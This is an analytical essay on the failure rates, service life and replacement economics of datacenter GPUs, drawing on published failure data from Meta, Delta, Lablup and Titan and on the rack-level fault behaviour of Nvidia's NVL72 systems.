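Hardware's failure rate changes with age in a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. The rate is high at first, as bad solder joints, loose connectors and faulty parts cause early failures. It then settles at a low level, where most faults are random, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. Eventually it rises again as parts wear out. A few months of data from new machines mostly cover the early failures, so they are almost no help in estimating when parts will start to wear out.

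A new chip design has early faults in addition to those of each individual chip. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta added AMD's MI350X to a fleet that had used only Nvidia GPUs. It reports that the new chip's training-failure rate more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed faults that had appeared only at large scale. These included memory faults and silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error. An operator who replaces well-understood racks with a new generation has to find and fix such early faults again.

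### The 9 per cent figure

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, covers 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for a total of 220. The rest of the calculation is short:

220 ÷ 16,384 = 1.34 per cent in 54 days

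1.34 per cent × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1 per cent a year

Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives this 9 per cent as the annual failure rate of the processors and triples it to 27 per cent over three years. Even if the rate stayed constant, only about 24 per cent of GPUs would fail in that time, because some would fail more than once.

The bigger problem is that the 220 events are interruptions, not GPU replacements. Meta doesn't report how many GPUs it replaced, and one bad GPU can stop a job several times before engineers identify it. Meta does report that only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention, but automatic recovery can include moving the job to a different server and leaving the faulty one for later, so this is weaker evidence of healthy chips than it seems.

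The result also depends on which categories the sum includes. Adding four smaller ones, including faults in the GPU's on-chip memory and its control processor, raises the total to 268 interruptions and the rate to 11 per cent.

A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table compares the two jobs, assuming eight GPUs per server.

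| Interruptions per 100 GPUs per year | Llama 3 | Newer job |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 17 | 10.5 |
| Faulty GPU | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| GPU memory | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Faulty GPU and memory together | 9.1 | 3.2 |

On the measure that gave 9 per cent, the newer job's rate is about 3 per cent. Nearly all the improvement is in the "faulty GPU" row. Salpekar and colleagues attribute it to fixing specific faults and aggressively removing malfunctioning GPUs. Some GPU faults may have been counted in another category, because a further 18 per cent of interruptions involved devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections, and some of those devices were GPUs. Counting all of these interruptions as GPU faults would raise the rate to about 5 per cent, still well below 9.

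Interruption rates also don't rise in proportion to the number of chips. At the newer job's rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes. Something besides the chips must account for the difference, perhaps the network needed to connect several buildings at that size.

### Delta's error logs and its six replaced GPUs

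Better data on dead chips come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, because Cui and colleagues counted replacements there as well as errors. They followed 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days.

The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, about 13 per GPU per year, and the H100s logged 1,821, about 7.5 per GPU per year. Most came from the unit that translates memory addresses, and a bug in a user's program can trigger that kind of error on a chip with no defect. Over the same periods, the operators replaced four A100s that wouldn't start and two H100s with memory faults that the spare rows couldn't fix.

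The A100s had one replacement for every 3,700 critical errors. The annualised replacement rates are about 0.4 per cent for the A100 and 0.8 per cent for the H100. Because the H100 rate is based on only two replacements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3 per cent, so the Delta data don't show that H100s need replacing more often than A100s.

Cui and colleagues calculate that an H100 has an uncorrectable memory error every 88,768 hours on average, compared with every 283,271 hours for an A100. Most of the difference comes from memory capacity, since these H100s have 96 gigabytes and the A100s have 40. Per gigabyte, the H100's error rate is only about a third higher. At the H100's rate per gigabyte, a B300 with 288 gigabytes would have an uncorrectable error about every three and a half years, unless its memory is more reliable. The H100 also has no more spare memory rows than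 the A100, and eight of the 24 row replacements attempted on H100s failed.

Other parts improved in the H100s. The A100s' control processors produced 3,857 errors and the H100s' only three. The A100s had 1,922 NVLink errors and the H100s none. Cui and colleagues credit better drivers and the tighter packaging of Delta's H100s, which share a module with their CPU. They also suspect that a change in how the driver logs NVLink errors may explain part of the drop.

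Most outages were short, but some lasted most of a day. The average was 0.9 hours for an A100 server and 2.2 hours for an H100 server, but a memory error on one H100 kept its server out of service for 19 hours. Operators usually wait for other jobs on a server to finish before rebooting it, so the outage can last far longer than the reset. The estimated availability of each server was more than 99 per cent.

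Delta's errors also followed the first part of the bathtub curve. The A100 system produced a critical error every 0.15 hours on average during testing, before the machine opened to users, and every 1.4 hours in normal operation. The A100s' error rate then rose and fell without a clear trend for two and a half years, so there was no sign of wear-out in that time. But these GPUs ran under mild conditions. They were in use about half the time, and liquid cooling kept their average temperature at 40°C.

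### First figures for Blackwell

Lablup has data on 504 B200s in 63 servers, which trained a Korean language model in late 2025. In 55 days, the operators recorded 17 failure events:

| Event | Number |
|---|---|
| NVLink error | 5 |
| Memory error | 2 |
| GPU fell off the bus | 2 |
| Control processor not responding | 1 |
| Server unreachable | 2 |
| Other, such as slow performance | 5 |

Nvidia's driver reported the first ten as GPU faults. Eight called for a reset or reboot, and the other two, both memory errors, called for only a program restart. Ten faults in 55 days is a rate of 13 per 100 GPUs per year, but with so few events the true rate could be from 6 to 24. The error codes don't show how many GPUs the operators replaced.

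NVLink errors made up 29 per cent of the events, compared with 1.7 per cent in a ByteDance study that Lablup uses as a reference. Five events are too few to show a weakness in Blackwell's faster links. The two companies also monitored different things, and Lablup's error codes don't cover slow server connections or network-card failures.

When operators distrust a server, they leave it out of the next training run. In Lablup's data, which cover 73 days and 224 runs, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. At least two of the three were repeatedly left out because training ran slowly on them. An exclusion doesn't prove that the hardware is defective, because operators also leave servers out as a precaution.

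Failures are similarly concentrated in Meta's newer data, where engineers traced 37 interruptions from wrong numerical results to seven servers. In both cases, a few bad machines raise the average failure rate, and removing or repairing them helps more than replacing the whole generation would.

### Which figures can be compared

Cao and colleagues recorded 58 incidents in a year of running a cluster of 128 used V100 GPUs. Resets fixed 50 of them, and the other eight required new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. Cao and colleagues divide all eight by the 128 GPUs to get a device failure rate of 6.25 per cent, but the rate for GPUs alone is 0.8 per cent. They had stress-tested the cards beforehand and rejected unsuitable ones, so the GPU rate is too low for used GPUs in general.

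| Hardware | Type of event | Events | Per 100 GPUs per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Uncorrectable memory errors | 24 | 9.9 | Cui and colleagues |
| A100 | Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 3.1 | Cui and colleagues |
| B200 | GPU faults reported by the driver | 10 | 13 | Lablup |
| H100 | Interruptions from GPU or memory faults | 220 | 9.1 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| GPUs in Meta's newer job | Interruptions from GPU or memory faults | 205 | about 3.2 | Salpekar and colleagues |
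| H100 | Replacements | 2 | 0.8 | Cui and colleagues |
| A100 | Replacements | 4 | 0.4 | Cui and colleagues |
| V100, second-hand | Replacements | 1 | 0.8 | Cao and colleagues |

The two Meta rates are reasonably comparable, since the same company ran both jobs and used similar categories. Lablup's rate of 13 is higher than Meta's 9.1, but half of it comes from NVLink errors, which Meta doesn't list separately. Lablup's two memory errors scale to 2.6 per 100 GPUs per year, close to Meta's memory figures.

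Delta's memory errors can't be compared directly with Meta's interruptions, even though the figures, 9.9 and 9.1, are close. Cui and colleagues counted every uncorrectable error in Delta's logs, whether or not a program was running on the GPU, while Meta counted the times its job stopped.

Only the last three rows cover GPUs that needed replacing. Their rates are all below 1 per cent a year, but they are based on a total of seven such GPUs, in clusters far smaller than a large cloud company's.

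*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running after hardware faults, cites an IBM report of much higher hardware failure rates, 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. That would be 24 to 60 per cent a year, but it is unclear what IBM counted. If it counted whole servers of eight GPUs, the annual rate per GPU would be 3 to 7.5 per cent, which is in line with Meta's interruptions. That rate would also include failures of other parts of the server.

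Nearly all these data come from training or scientific computing. A training job stops when any of its thousands of GPUs fails, so its operators find out about every serious fault. A GPU is no less likely to break during inference, but the failure stops only the copy of the model running on that GPU and the others grouped with it, so it affects far fewer users.

### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

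In October 2024, an anonymous investor who posts as Tech Fund published part of an interview with an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The architect said that GPUs in constant heavy use would last three years at most. Shilov covered the claim in a news story, which gave one to two years as the typical lifetime at 60 to 70 per cent utilisation. Shilov said that he couldn't verify the architect's identity, but people who repeat the claim tend to leave this out.

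In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the quotation to the investor's post. The screenshot resembled others from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer investors' questions. Goedecke thinks the source was probably an architect at Google, but notes that paid experts have a reason to sound confident even when guessing. The quoted estimate begins with "I think" and includes no failure data.

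The Meta figures in Shilov's own article don't support the claim. Even if every one of the 220 interruptions had destroyed a GPU, three quarters of the GPUs would still be working after three years at that rate. An average life of two years would mean losing about half the fleet each year, or roughly 1,200 of the 16,384 GPUs in 54 days. But the H100s may have been too new to show wear, so testing the claim also requires data from older machines.

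The best such data come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran for nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed the lifetimes of its 18,688 GPUs, which add up to more than 100,000 years of operation.

Titan's GPUs sat in three stacked cages, with cold air blowing in from below. Goedecke reads the study's survival chart as showing that more than 95 per cent of the GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. That is a loss of at most 1.7 per cent a year. After six years, more than 90 per cent of the GPUs in the lowest positions of that cage were still working, as were more than 60 per cent of those in its highest positions. GPUs in the top cage did worse.

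Titan is an imperfect precedent. Its operators had to rework the GPUs three times, twice because of the mechanical assembly and once because of the circuit boards. This rework makes it harder to separate ageing from manufacturing defects. Titan's GPUs were also rated at 235 watts, about a tenth of Rubin's reported rating. Still, most of the well-cooled GPUs lasted at least twice as long as the supposed maximum.

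Statements from cloud companies also rule out three years as a hard upper limit on how long accelerators last. Goedecke cites the chief executive of Amazon Web Services as saying in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so the oldest could have been almost six years old. Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation. Neither statement gives a survival rate, because Amazon may have replaced many GPUs inside servers that it never retired, and Google's old TPUs could be the survivors of a larger group.

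A weaker version of the claim may be true. Some heavily used, badly cooled GPUs surely fail within three years, as some of Titan's did. A GPU's economic life, or the period over which its owner writes it off, can also end by then, even if the chip still works.

### How heat wears out chips, memory and solder

The damage inside a chip comes mostly from atoms moving where they shouldn't. In its thinnest wires, the current slowly pushes metal atoms along, until a gap opens or two wires touch. Defects also build up in the insulating layers of the transistors, which makes the transistors slower and can eventually cause a short circuit. Both processes speed up with voltage or current, and with temperature:

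speed of wear ∝ e^(−E ÷ kT)

Here T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy an atom needs to move. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for chips, wear at 95°C is 1.9 times as fast as at 85°C. At 85°C, it is more than 30 times as fast as at 37°C, the average temperature of Delta's H100s. Delta's good record is therefore weak evidence about chips that run hot for years, although its failure rate wouldn't rise 30-fold in a hotter hall, because many failures have other causes.

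Power caps should therefore extend a chip's life as well as save electricity. With the thermal resistance of 0.022°C per watt calculated earlier for Rubin, lowering the limit from 2,300 to 1,800 watts makes the chip 11°C cooler at full load. By the same formula, that would roughly halve the rate of wear, and a lower voltage would reduce it further.

Changes in temperature damage solder more than steady heat does. A circuit board expands several times as much as silicon when it warms. If the difference is 12 millionths per degree, a 50-degree rise moves the board 15 micrometres relative to the silicon at a point 25 millimetres from the centre of the package. A solder bump there may be only about 100 micrometres high, and it bends by 15 micrometres each time the chip heats up and cools down, until it eventually cracks. As a rough rule, the number of cycles it lasts falls with the square of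 the temperature swing, so doubling the swing cuts the number to a quarter.

Connectors can work loose in the same way. On Delta, ten errors involved an A100 GPU falling off the bus. According to Cui and colleagues, the usual cause is a loose connection between GPU and board, or a contact that has failed after repeated heating and cooling.

This complicates the architect's advice to use GPUs less so they last longer. A GPU that runs day and night stays hot, which wears out its wires and transistors. One that serves users by day and idles at night is cooler on average, but its solder heats up and cools down one extra time each day, or about 1,800 times in five years. Training can switch a GPU's power up and down within milliseconds, but this is too fast for the whole package to heat and cool in step, so those swings wear the solder less than their number would imply.

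High-bandwidth memory has several of these problems. Its thin memory chips are stacked next to the hot processor, and heat from the lower chips has to pass through the upper ones. Memory cells also lose their charge faster when hot. Cui and colleagues suggest that the H100's larger number of memory stacks, which makes heat harder to remove, and its lower signal voltage may contribute to its higher error rate, but they haven't tested either explanation.

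*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* found that GPU reliability depended on heat dissipation, and GPUs higher in the stack, where the air was already warm, failed sooner.

### What nobody knows yet about kilowatt chips

The first GB200 racks have been running for about two years and the first Vera Rubin racks for a few months, so even a complete record of their failures couldn't show when these chips will wear out.

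Liquid cooling could reduce failures because it holds temperatures steadier than air and avoids Titan's problem of warm air reaching the upper GPUs. But other features of newer hardware could increase them. Rubin accepts coolant at 45°C, which is hotter than the average GPU on Delta, even before the chip adds any heat. Larger packages place some of the solder farther from the centre, where it bends more. Rubin also relies on a layer of liquid metal under the cold plate, and it will take years of service to find out how well that layer and its gold barrier last.

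If the GPUs in an NVL72 were replaced at the same rate as Delta's H100s, the rack would lose about three of its 72 GPUs in five years. At 3 per cent a year, the top of the range that Delta's data allow, it would lose about eleven. The owner could replace either number from spare parts, and neither loss would by itself force the purchase of a new rack. But these rough estimates cover only the GPUs. A rack-scale system also has parts that an ordinary server lacks, such as the cable backplane that joins its trays, and these can fail too.

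## What one fault costs in a rack of 72 linked GPUs

When a GPU fails in an ordinary 8-GPU server, the job on that server usually stops, which interrupts the other seven GPUs. The same failure in an NVL72 rack can interrupt 71 healthy GPUs. If one GPU in a thousand is broken, at random, about 0.8 per cent of 8-GPU servers contain a broken GPU, compared with 7 per cent of 72-GPU racks. Each failure affects a larger share of the cluster when jobs link more GPUs together. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), a paper on training with failed GPUs, calls this effect amplification.

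### What all 72 GPUs depend on

Each compute tray has its own CPUs, memory and network cards, but the trays share the rest of the rack. All NVLink traffic goes through the nine switch trays, which connect to the compute trays through a backplane of copper cables behind them. Technicians replace these cables in blocks called cable cartridges. One busbar supplies the electricity, and one set of manifolds supplies the coolant.

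The power shelves are the least worrying of these shared parts because racks normally have a spare. Lenovo lists redundant power shelves for its GB300 rack, and Vera Rubin's reference design also includes a spare. The rack has no backup cooling of its own. The NVLink switch chips in a GB200 rack are liquid-cooled too, according to NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems*, so losing coolant stops the internal network as well as the computing.

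In the table, the first three rows follow Nvidia's instructions for the GB200, and the others follow from the rack's layout.

| Failed part | GPUs that lose NVLink | What can still run |
|---|---|---|
| A GPU, or one of its links to a switch chip | 1 | Jobs on the other 71 GPUs |
| Compute tray | 4 | Jobs on the other 68 |
| Switch chip or switch tray | 72 | Jobs that don't need NVLink |
| One power shelf | None, if there is a spare | Everything |
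| Coolant joint inside a compute tray | 4, once a technician removes the tray | Jobs on the other 68 |
| Coolant manifold or busbar | 72 | Nothing |

### Which faults an operator can isolate

According to Nvidia's *GB200 NVL Partition User Guide* (2025), if a GPU fails, the job using it crashes. The control software marks that GPU as cut off from NVLink, and the operator can then restart the job on the other GPUs. The same happens when a single link between a GPU and a switch chip fails, even though the GPU has 17 other links.

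A switch fault is much worse. Each GPU has one link to every switch chip, as Raffi and colleagues describe, so a broken switch tray affects all 72 GPUs. Each GPU should still have 16 of its 18 links, but under the July 2025 version of Nvidia's guide, all 72 lose NVLink and the operator can use them only as separate GPUs. Each has about 190 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for a model with 70 billion parameters but not for the largest models. The wiring doesn't require this restriction, so Nvidia may have relaxed it since.

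Operators can divide a rack into partitions, groups of GPUs that can't reach each other over NVLink. A compute-tray fault then crashes only the jobs in its own partition, but a switch fault crashes every job in the rack. In the version of the GB200 that spreads 72 GPUs over two racks, a switch fault mainly affects the 36 GPUs in one rack. This version also needs extra cables between the racks, and if someone plugs them in wrongly, the control software marks every partition unhealthy until a technician corrects the wiring.

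An operator can replace a compute tray without stopping the rack. The operator moves the faulty tray's GPUs into an "out for repair" partition, switches the tray off and pulls it out. A technician puts the repaired or replacement tray in the same slot, and the operator returns its GPUs to the original partition. Switch trays need more care, as the title of Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray replacement (trained technician only)* shows. A cable cartridge connects many trays, so replacing a cartridge almost certainly means stopping the whole rack.

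A repaired tray can't return to work immediately, though the repair may be quick. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, trained its model Beam on GB300 NVL72 racks. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each repaired node (one compute tray) had to pass a 2 to 2.5-hour stress test of its GPUs, CPUs and connections.

### When a coolant joint leaks

How much equipment a leak affects depends on where it is. The self-sealing couplings confine a leak inside a tray to that tray, unless liquid has already dripped onto the trays below. No coupling can isolate a leak in the manifold, so the operator has to stop and drain the rack. If several racks share a coolant distribution unit (CDU), the others may also lose pressure until someone closes the valves to the leaking rack.

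A rack has 27 trays, each with an inlet and an outlet, so it has at least 54 couplings. If one coupling in 10,000 leaked each year, a hall with 100 racks would have a leak about every two years. That rate is invented, and operators have published little about the real one. Reflection AI's account of its hardware failures doesn't mention leaks, but this is weak evidence that they are rare, because the company relied on outside providers for repairs and might have seen a leak only as a node that stopped responding.

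### Why operators hold trays in reserve

Suppose each of the 18 compute trays works 99 per cent of the time, and they fail independently. All 18 are then working 83 per cent of the time (0.99^18). Exactly one tray is down 15 per cent of the time, and exactly two are down 1.3 per cent of the time.

| Trays the job needs | Chance that enough are working | Hours a year without enough | Average number of trays doing useful work |
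|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 83.5% | 1,450 | 15.0 |
| 17 | 98.6% | 121 | 16.8 |
| 16 | 99.93% | 6 | 16.0 |

The last column assumes that the job stops completely when it has too few trays. Holding one tray in reserve is best by that measure, but it leaves 68 GPUs, an awkward number for dividing up a model. DeepSeek R1's 256 experts per layer divide evenly among 64 GPUs but not among 68. Engineers generally prefer powers of two for this reason.

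Reflection AI ran its main job on 16 of the 18 trays in each rack, or 64 of the 72 GPUs. Its software chose the 16 trays that performed best, and the other two ran less important work until the main job needed them.

The assumption that a tray works 99 per cent of the time is plausible. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 17 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year, or 0.68 for a tray of four. The simulation in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* attributes 78 per cent of failures to hardware and assumes that each of these takes three to five days to fix. If each repair takes four days, a tray would be out of service for about two days a year and work 99.4 per cent of the time. Reflection AI's pretraining run had to recover 103 times in 20.2 days on 6,144 GPUs, or about 30 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year. The same assumptions then give 99.0 per cent. Both percentages are probably too low, because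 many interruptions don't put a tray out of service for days.

Holding back two trays produces more work than using all 18 only if each tray is in working order less than about 99.35 per cent of the time. If repairs took one day instead of four, that figure would be above 99.7 per cent even at Reflection AI's failure rate, and the operator would do better to use all 18 and accept an occasional stop. The calculation leaves out the time needed to restart a job, and including it would strengthen the case for holding trays back.

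A site has to provide power for all 18 trays in a rack even if two are idle, so keeping two in reserve reduces tokens per megawatt by a ninth. Vera Rubin's 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt in the DeepSeek R1 test would fall to about 85,700. In a 4-megawatt hall with 17 Vera Rubin racks, the reserve would be 136 GPUs, nearly two racks' worth. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the full cost of a GB200 rack at about $3.9 million for a large cloud company, including its share of networking and storage. Two of the rack's 18 trays account for roughly $430,000 of that. Running less important work on the reserve trays recovers part of the loss.

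Ordinary servers need far fewer spares because any one of them can replace any other. A hundred NVL72 racks contain 1,800 trays, of which an average of 18 would be down at once, and rarely more than 31. If trays were interchangeable across racks, 31 spares would be enough. But a replacement has to be in the same rack to use that rack's NVLink network, so each rack needs its own spares, and two per rack comes to 200.

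### Faults that stop every tray at once

The calculation also assumes that trays fail independently, but they share switches, power and cooling. If faults in these shared parts stopped the rack for a total of 0.5 per cent of the time, the time with fewer than 16 working trays would rise from 6 hours a year to 50, and a third or fourth reserve tray would barely reduce it.

Reflection AI had several faults of this kind. Switch failures caused most of its NVLink faults. Several power events made its entire fleet unusable, and it attributes most of its sudden node crashes to power faults. Another fault took down several racks at once. To be protected against such events, a service needs spare capacity in other racks, preferably with a separate power supply and coolant loop.

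### Moving a service and restarting a training run

An operator usually runs many copies of a model. When a fault stops one copy, software can send new requests to the others and start a replacement on healthy GPUs. Users lose the answers in progress, and the new GPUs have to process each interrupted conversation again because its KV cache is gone. A copy spread over 64 GPUs produces cheaper tokens than one on eight, but its failure disrupts more users.

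After a fault, a training job usually has to restart as a whole from its last checkpoint. Nvidia's communication library adds to the problem because it maps the connections between GPUs when a job starts, so a link that fails later leaves it with an outdated map (Borrill 2026, *The Ghost in the Datacenter*). Borrill is promoting a rival network design, but this point doesn't depend on it. On the Delta supercomputer, Cui and colleagues found that 66 per cent of NVLink errors led to a failed job, but in the other cases the job finished successfully.

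Reflection AI used about 10,500 GPUs in GB300 NVL72 racks for about four weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Roughly 80 per cent of the run's resources went to inference, as the model attempted tasks, and the rest went to updating the model.

The company recorded 99 failures during the run, and software resolved 89 of them automatically. Staff restored the service in two cases where automatic recovery failed. Seven other recovery attempts were interrupted, and the record doesn't show whether recovery from the remaining failure was automatic. Only about 16 per cent of the failures hit the part that updated the model and forced it to restart. When a serving process failed, software could usually replace it on healthy nodes while training continued.

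Even these local repairs sometimes affected healthy hardware. The nodes serving one copy had to be in the same rack, so if a rack had too few healthy nodes left, the software moved the whole copy to another rack. The fault that took down several racks caused one training batch to lose about 7 per cent of its groups of attempts.

The 89 successes show that automatic recovery usually worked, but not how often racks fail or how long each outage lasted. A failed part could still need repair after the work had moved elsewhere. The successes were also all on the GB300 version, which came after the GB200 and before Vera Rubin.

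Restarts wasted much more GPU time during pretraining, when all 6,144 GPUs worked on one job. The job had to recover every 4.7 hours on average. It typically took 9.7 minutes to complete its first new step, but then ran below full speed for most of an hour. In 19 cases, it crashed again before regaining full speed.

After a planned relaunch near the end of the run, better fault handling raised the share of time spent on work that contributed to the finished model from 73.2 to 92.3 per cent. The changes included more robust detection of bad hardware and adjusted alert thresholds and checkpoint intervals. Much of the earlier lost time therefore came from how the system responded to faults.

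### The GB200's difficult first year

In August 2025, ten months after the first GB200 rack started running at Microsoft, Patel and Nishball reported that the copper backplane was still unreliable. Faults appeared even after burn-in, a long period of heavy load meant to expose weak parts before customers use a rack. No one had yet completed a large training run on these racks, and AI labs were still using H100s, H200s and Google's TPUs for that work.

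Poor diagnostic tools made the faults harder to fix. For example, according to Lenovo's troubleshooting page for the GB300, when a GPU link's status is "Unknown", the fault may be in the GPU, the switch tray or the cable cartridge. A technician who guesses wrong replaces a working part and still has the fault. Patel and Nishball urged Nvidia to improve its tools and to demand that manufacturers test racks more strictly before handing them over.

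Downtime reduced the financial advantage of the new hardware. Patel and Nishball estimated that a GB200 GPU cost 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100. If the GB200 did twice as much work while running, it had to be available at least 80 per cent as often as the H100 to match the H100's cost per unit of work. They still described the GB200's introduction as only slightly slower than that of earlier generations, and expected considerable improvement by the end of 2025.

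The racks did become usable for large training runs. OpenAI released its first models trained partly on them no earlier than December 2025, and Reflection AI trained Beam on the GB300 version in 2026. Ibarra and colleagues say that Nvidia worked hard to fix the backplane. Reflection AI still had switch failures in the internal network, but its records don't allow a comparison with 2025.

### Vera Rubin's cableless trays

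A GB200 compute tray has internal cables. Workers have to connect them during assembly, and a technician may have to disconnect some of them to reach a broken part. Vera Rubin's trays have none, so there are fewer connections to get wrong. Ibarra and colleagues expected this simpler design, together with Nvidia's experience with the earlier backplane, to make production grow much faster than it had for Blackwell.

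The backplane is still copper. CoreWeave's July 2026 benchmark spread a model across a Vera Rubin rack, and Ibarra and colleagues took the results as evidence that the backplane worked well. But the benchmark used a single pre-production rack that wasn't networked to others, so it couldn't show how thousands of racks would perform in service.

Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*, reports that in July Jensen Huang rejected claims that manufacturing problems could delay the new Vera Rubin systems. In late August, Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, wrote that Vera Rubin was entering deployment but was not yet in volume production. Taiwanese suppliers were relying partly on continued orders for Blackwell racks.

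Shipments then rose quickly. Shilov puts Vera Rubin's sales in its first quarter at $20 billion, and TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货* (2026) reports that Nvidia called this the fastest product launch in its history. Nvidia had said the same about Blackwell in February 2025, after quarterly sales of $11 billion, and six months later Patel and Nishball described Blackwell's unreliable backplane. Vera Rubin does seem to have reached customers faster, but sales are weak evidence of how well the racks work once installed. Operators have not yet published the failure records needed to determine that.

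The next rack design, Kyber, may bring new early faults. All its GPUs would share another part, a hard-to-make circuit board that Li (2026) calls a midplane in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*.

Early faults are especially damaging at a power-limited site. If the new racks produce twice as much as the ones they replaced, they need a month of normal running for each month they are down to make up the output the old racks would have produced.

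## When it pays to replace hardware that still works

Most accelerators still work when their owners consider replacing them, so the decision is mainly financial. If the site has spare power, the operator can add new racks beside the old ones, and an old chip is worth keeping as long as it earns more than it costs to run. At a power-limited site, an old chip is worth keeping only if it earns more than a new chip would from the same power, after subtracting the price of the new chip.

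### With power to spare

An operator with spare power should keep an old chip running as long as

p × q > e × w + m

Here p is the price of a million tokens, and q is how many million tokens the chip produces per hour. The price of a kilowatt-hour is e, w is the chip's all-in power in kilowatts, and m is the other hourly running costs, such as repairs and staff. The purchase price doesn't appear because the owner has already paid it. An owner who could sell the chip should also count the resale value lost by waiting. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) describes one place to sell.

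Electricity costs little compared with the rent a GPU earns. A GB200 GPU with all-in power of 1.87 kilowatts uses about 15 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. SemiAnalysis's page on the NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 lists a retail rent of $4.00 an hour. If other running costs are twice the electricity bill, the total is 45 cents an hour, and the rent could fall by 89 per cent before the owner should switch the GPU off. With the rent and other costs unchanged, electricity would have to reach about $2 per kilowatt-hour, 25 times as much, before the owner should do so.

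If the GPU's income halved every year, as in the analysis Lockwood cites, it would fall by 89 per cent, to 45 cents, in a little over three years. A short economic life is therefore possible even where power is unlimited, but only if rents fall that fast.

### At a power-limited site

An operator with no spare power should replace old hardware when

R_new − R_old > K + (C_new − C_old)

All terms are in dollars per megawatt of site power per hour, averaged over the years the new hardware will run. R is income and C is running cost. K is the capital cost of the new hardware, including interest and installation, minus whatever the old hardware sells for.

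Ibarra and colleagues estimate what a GPU costs a large operator per hour, counting the hardware, the building and the electricity. Converting this to a cost per megawatt requires each GPU's all-in power. For the GB300, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GPUs. For Vera Rubin, the power can be calculated from the cost of its output tokens. At 350 tokens per second per user, a megawatt produces 255 million output tokens an hour at a cost of $4.18 per million, or $1,064 an hour. Each GPU costs $3.57 an hour, so a megawatt runs 298 GPUs.

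| | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership cost per GPU per hour | $1.84 | $2.36 | $3.57 |
| All-in power per GPU | 1.87 kW | about 2.1 kW | about 3.4 kW |
| GPUs per megawatt | 535 | 480 | 298 |
| Ownership cost per megawatt per hour | $984 | $1,133 | $1,064 |
| Electricity per megawatt per hour, at 8 cents | $80 | $80 | $80 |

A Rubin GPU costs almost twice as much as a GB200 GPU, but a megawatt of Rubin GPUs costs only 8 per cent more than a megawatt of GB200 GPUs, because a megawatt powers fewer Rubin GPUs.

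The bottom row is the same for all three generations because a full site uses all its power whichever generation it runs. Electricity therefore cancels out of C_new − C_old, and a higher power price doesn't make replacement more attractive at a power-limited site. The power price matters only if the old hardware no longer earns enough to pay for its electricity.

If other running costs are also similar and income rises in proportion to tokens, the rule becomes

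(g − 1) × R_old > K

where g is the efficiency ratio, the new hardware's tokens per megawatt divided by the old hardware's. Subtracting electricity from Rubin's ownership cost gives a K of about $984. This is too high in one respect, because it includes building costs that the operator pays anyway. It also leaves out the cost of refitting the hall and the output lost during the work.

### Where the decision flips

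The table shows the minimum a GB200 GPU must earn for replacing it with Rubin to pay, and how far token prices could fall from a level that supports the $4.00 rent before replacement no longer pays.

| Efficiency ratio | Replace if a GB200 GPU earns more than | Fall in token price that reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $6.13 an hour | Replacement doesn't pay at $4.00 |
| 1.6 | $3.07 | 23% |
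| 2 | $1.84 | 54% |
| 3.2 | $0.84 | 79% |
| 10 | $0.20 | 95% |

Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin's tokens cost about a third less than the GB200's at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about two thirds less at 200 to 250. Since the two systems cost nearly the same per megawatt, those gaps correspond to efficiency ratios of roughly 1.6 and 3.2, which are the realistic ones for a GB200 with current software. A moderate fall in prices would therefore make replacement a mistake for an ordinary chatbot, while prices would have to collapse to make it a mistake for a premium fast service.

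The same calculation works with token prices. At 300 tokens per second per user, a megawatt of Rubin produces 347 million output tokens an hour and a megawatt of GB300s about 64 million. The extra 283 million are worth more than $984 if they sell for at least $3.48 per million. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave the price of Kimi K2.6 as $4.00 per million output tokens. But 300 tokens per second is the GB300's top speed, at which it produces the fewest tokens per megawatt. Most owners would run it more slowly and sell far more tokens, so this example overstates the benefit of replacement.

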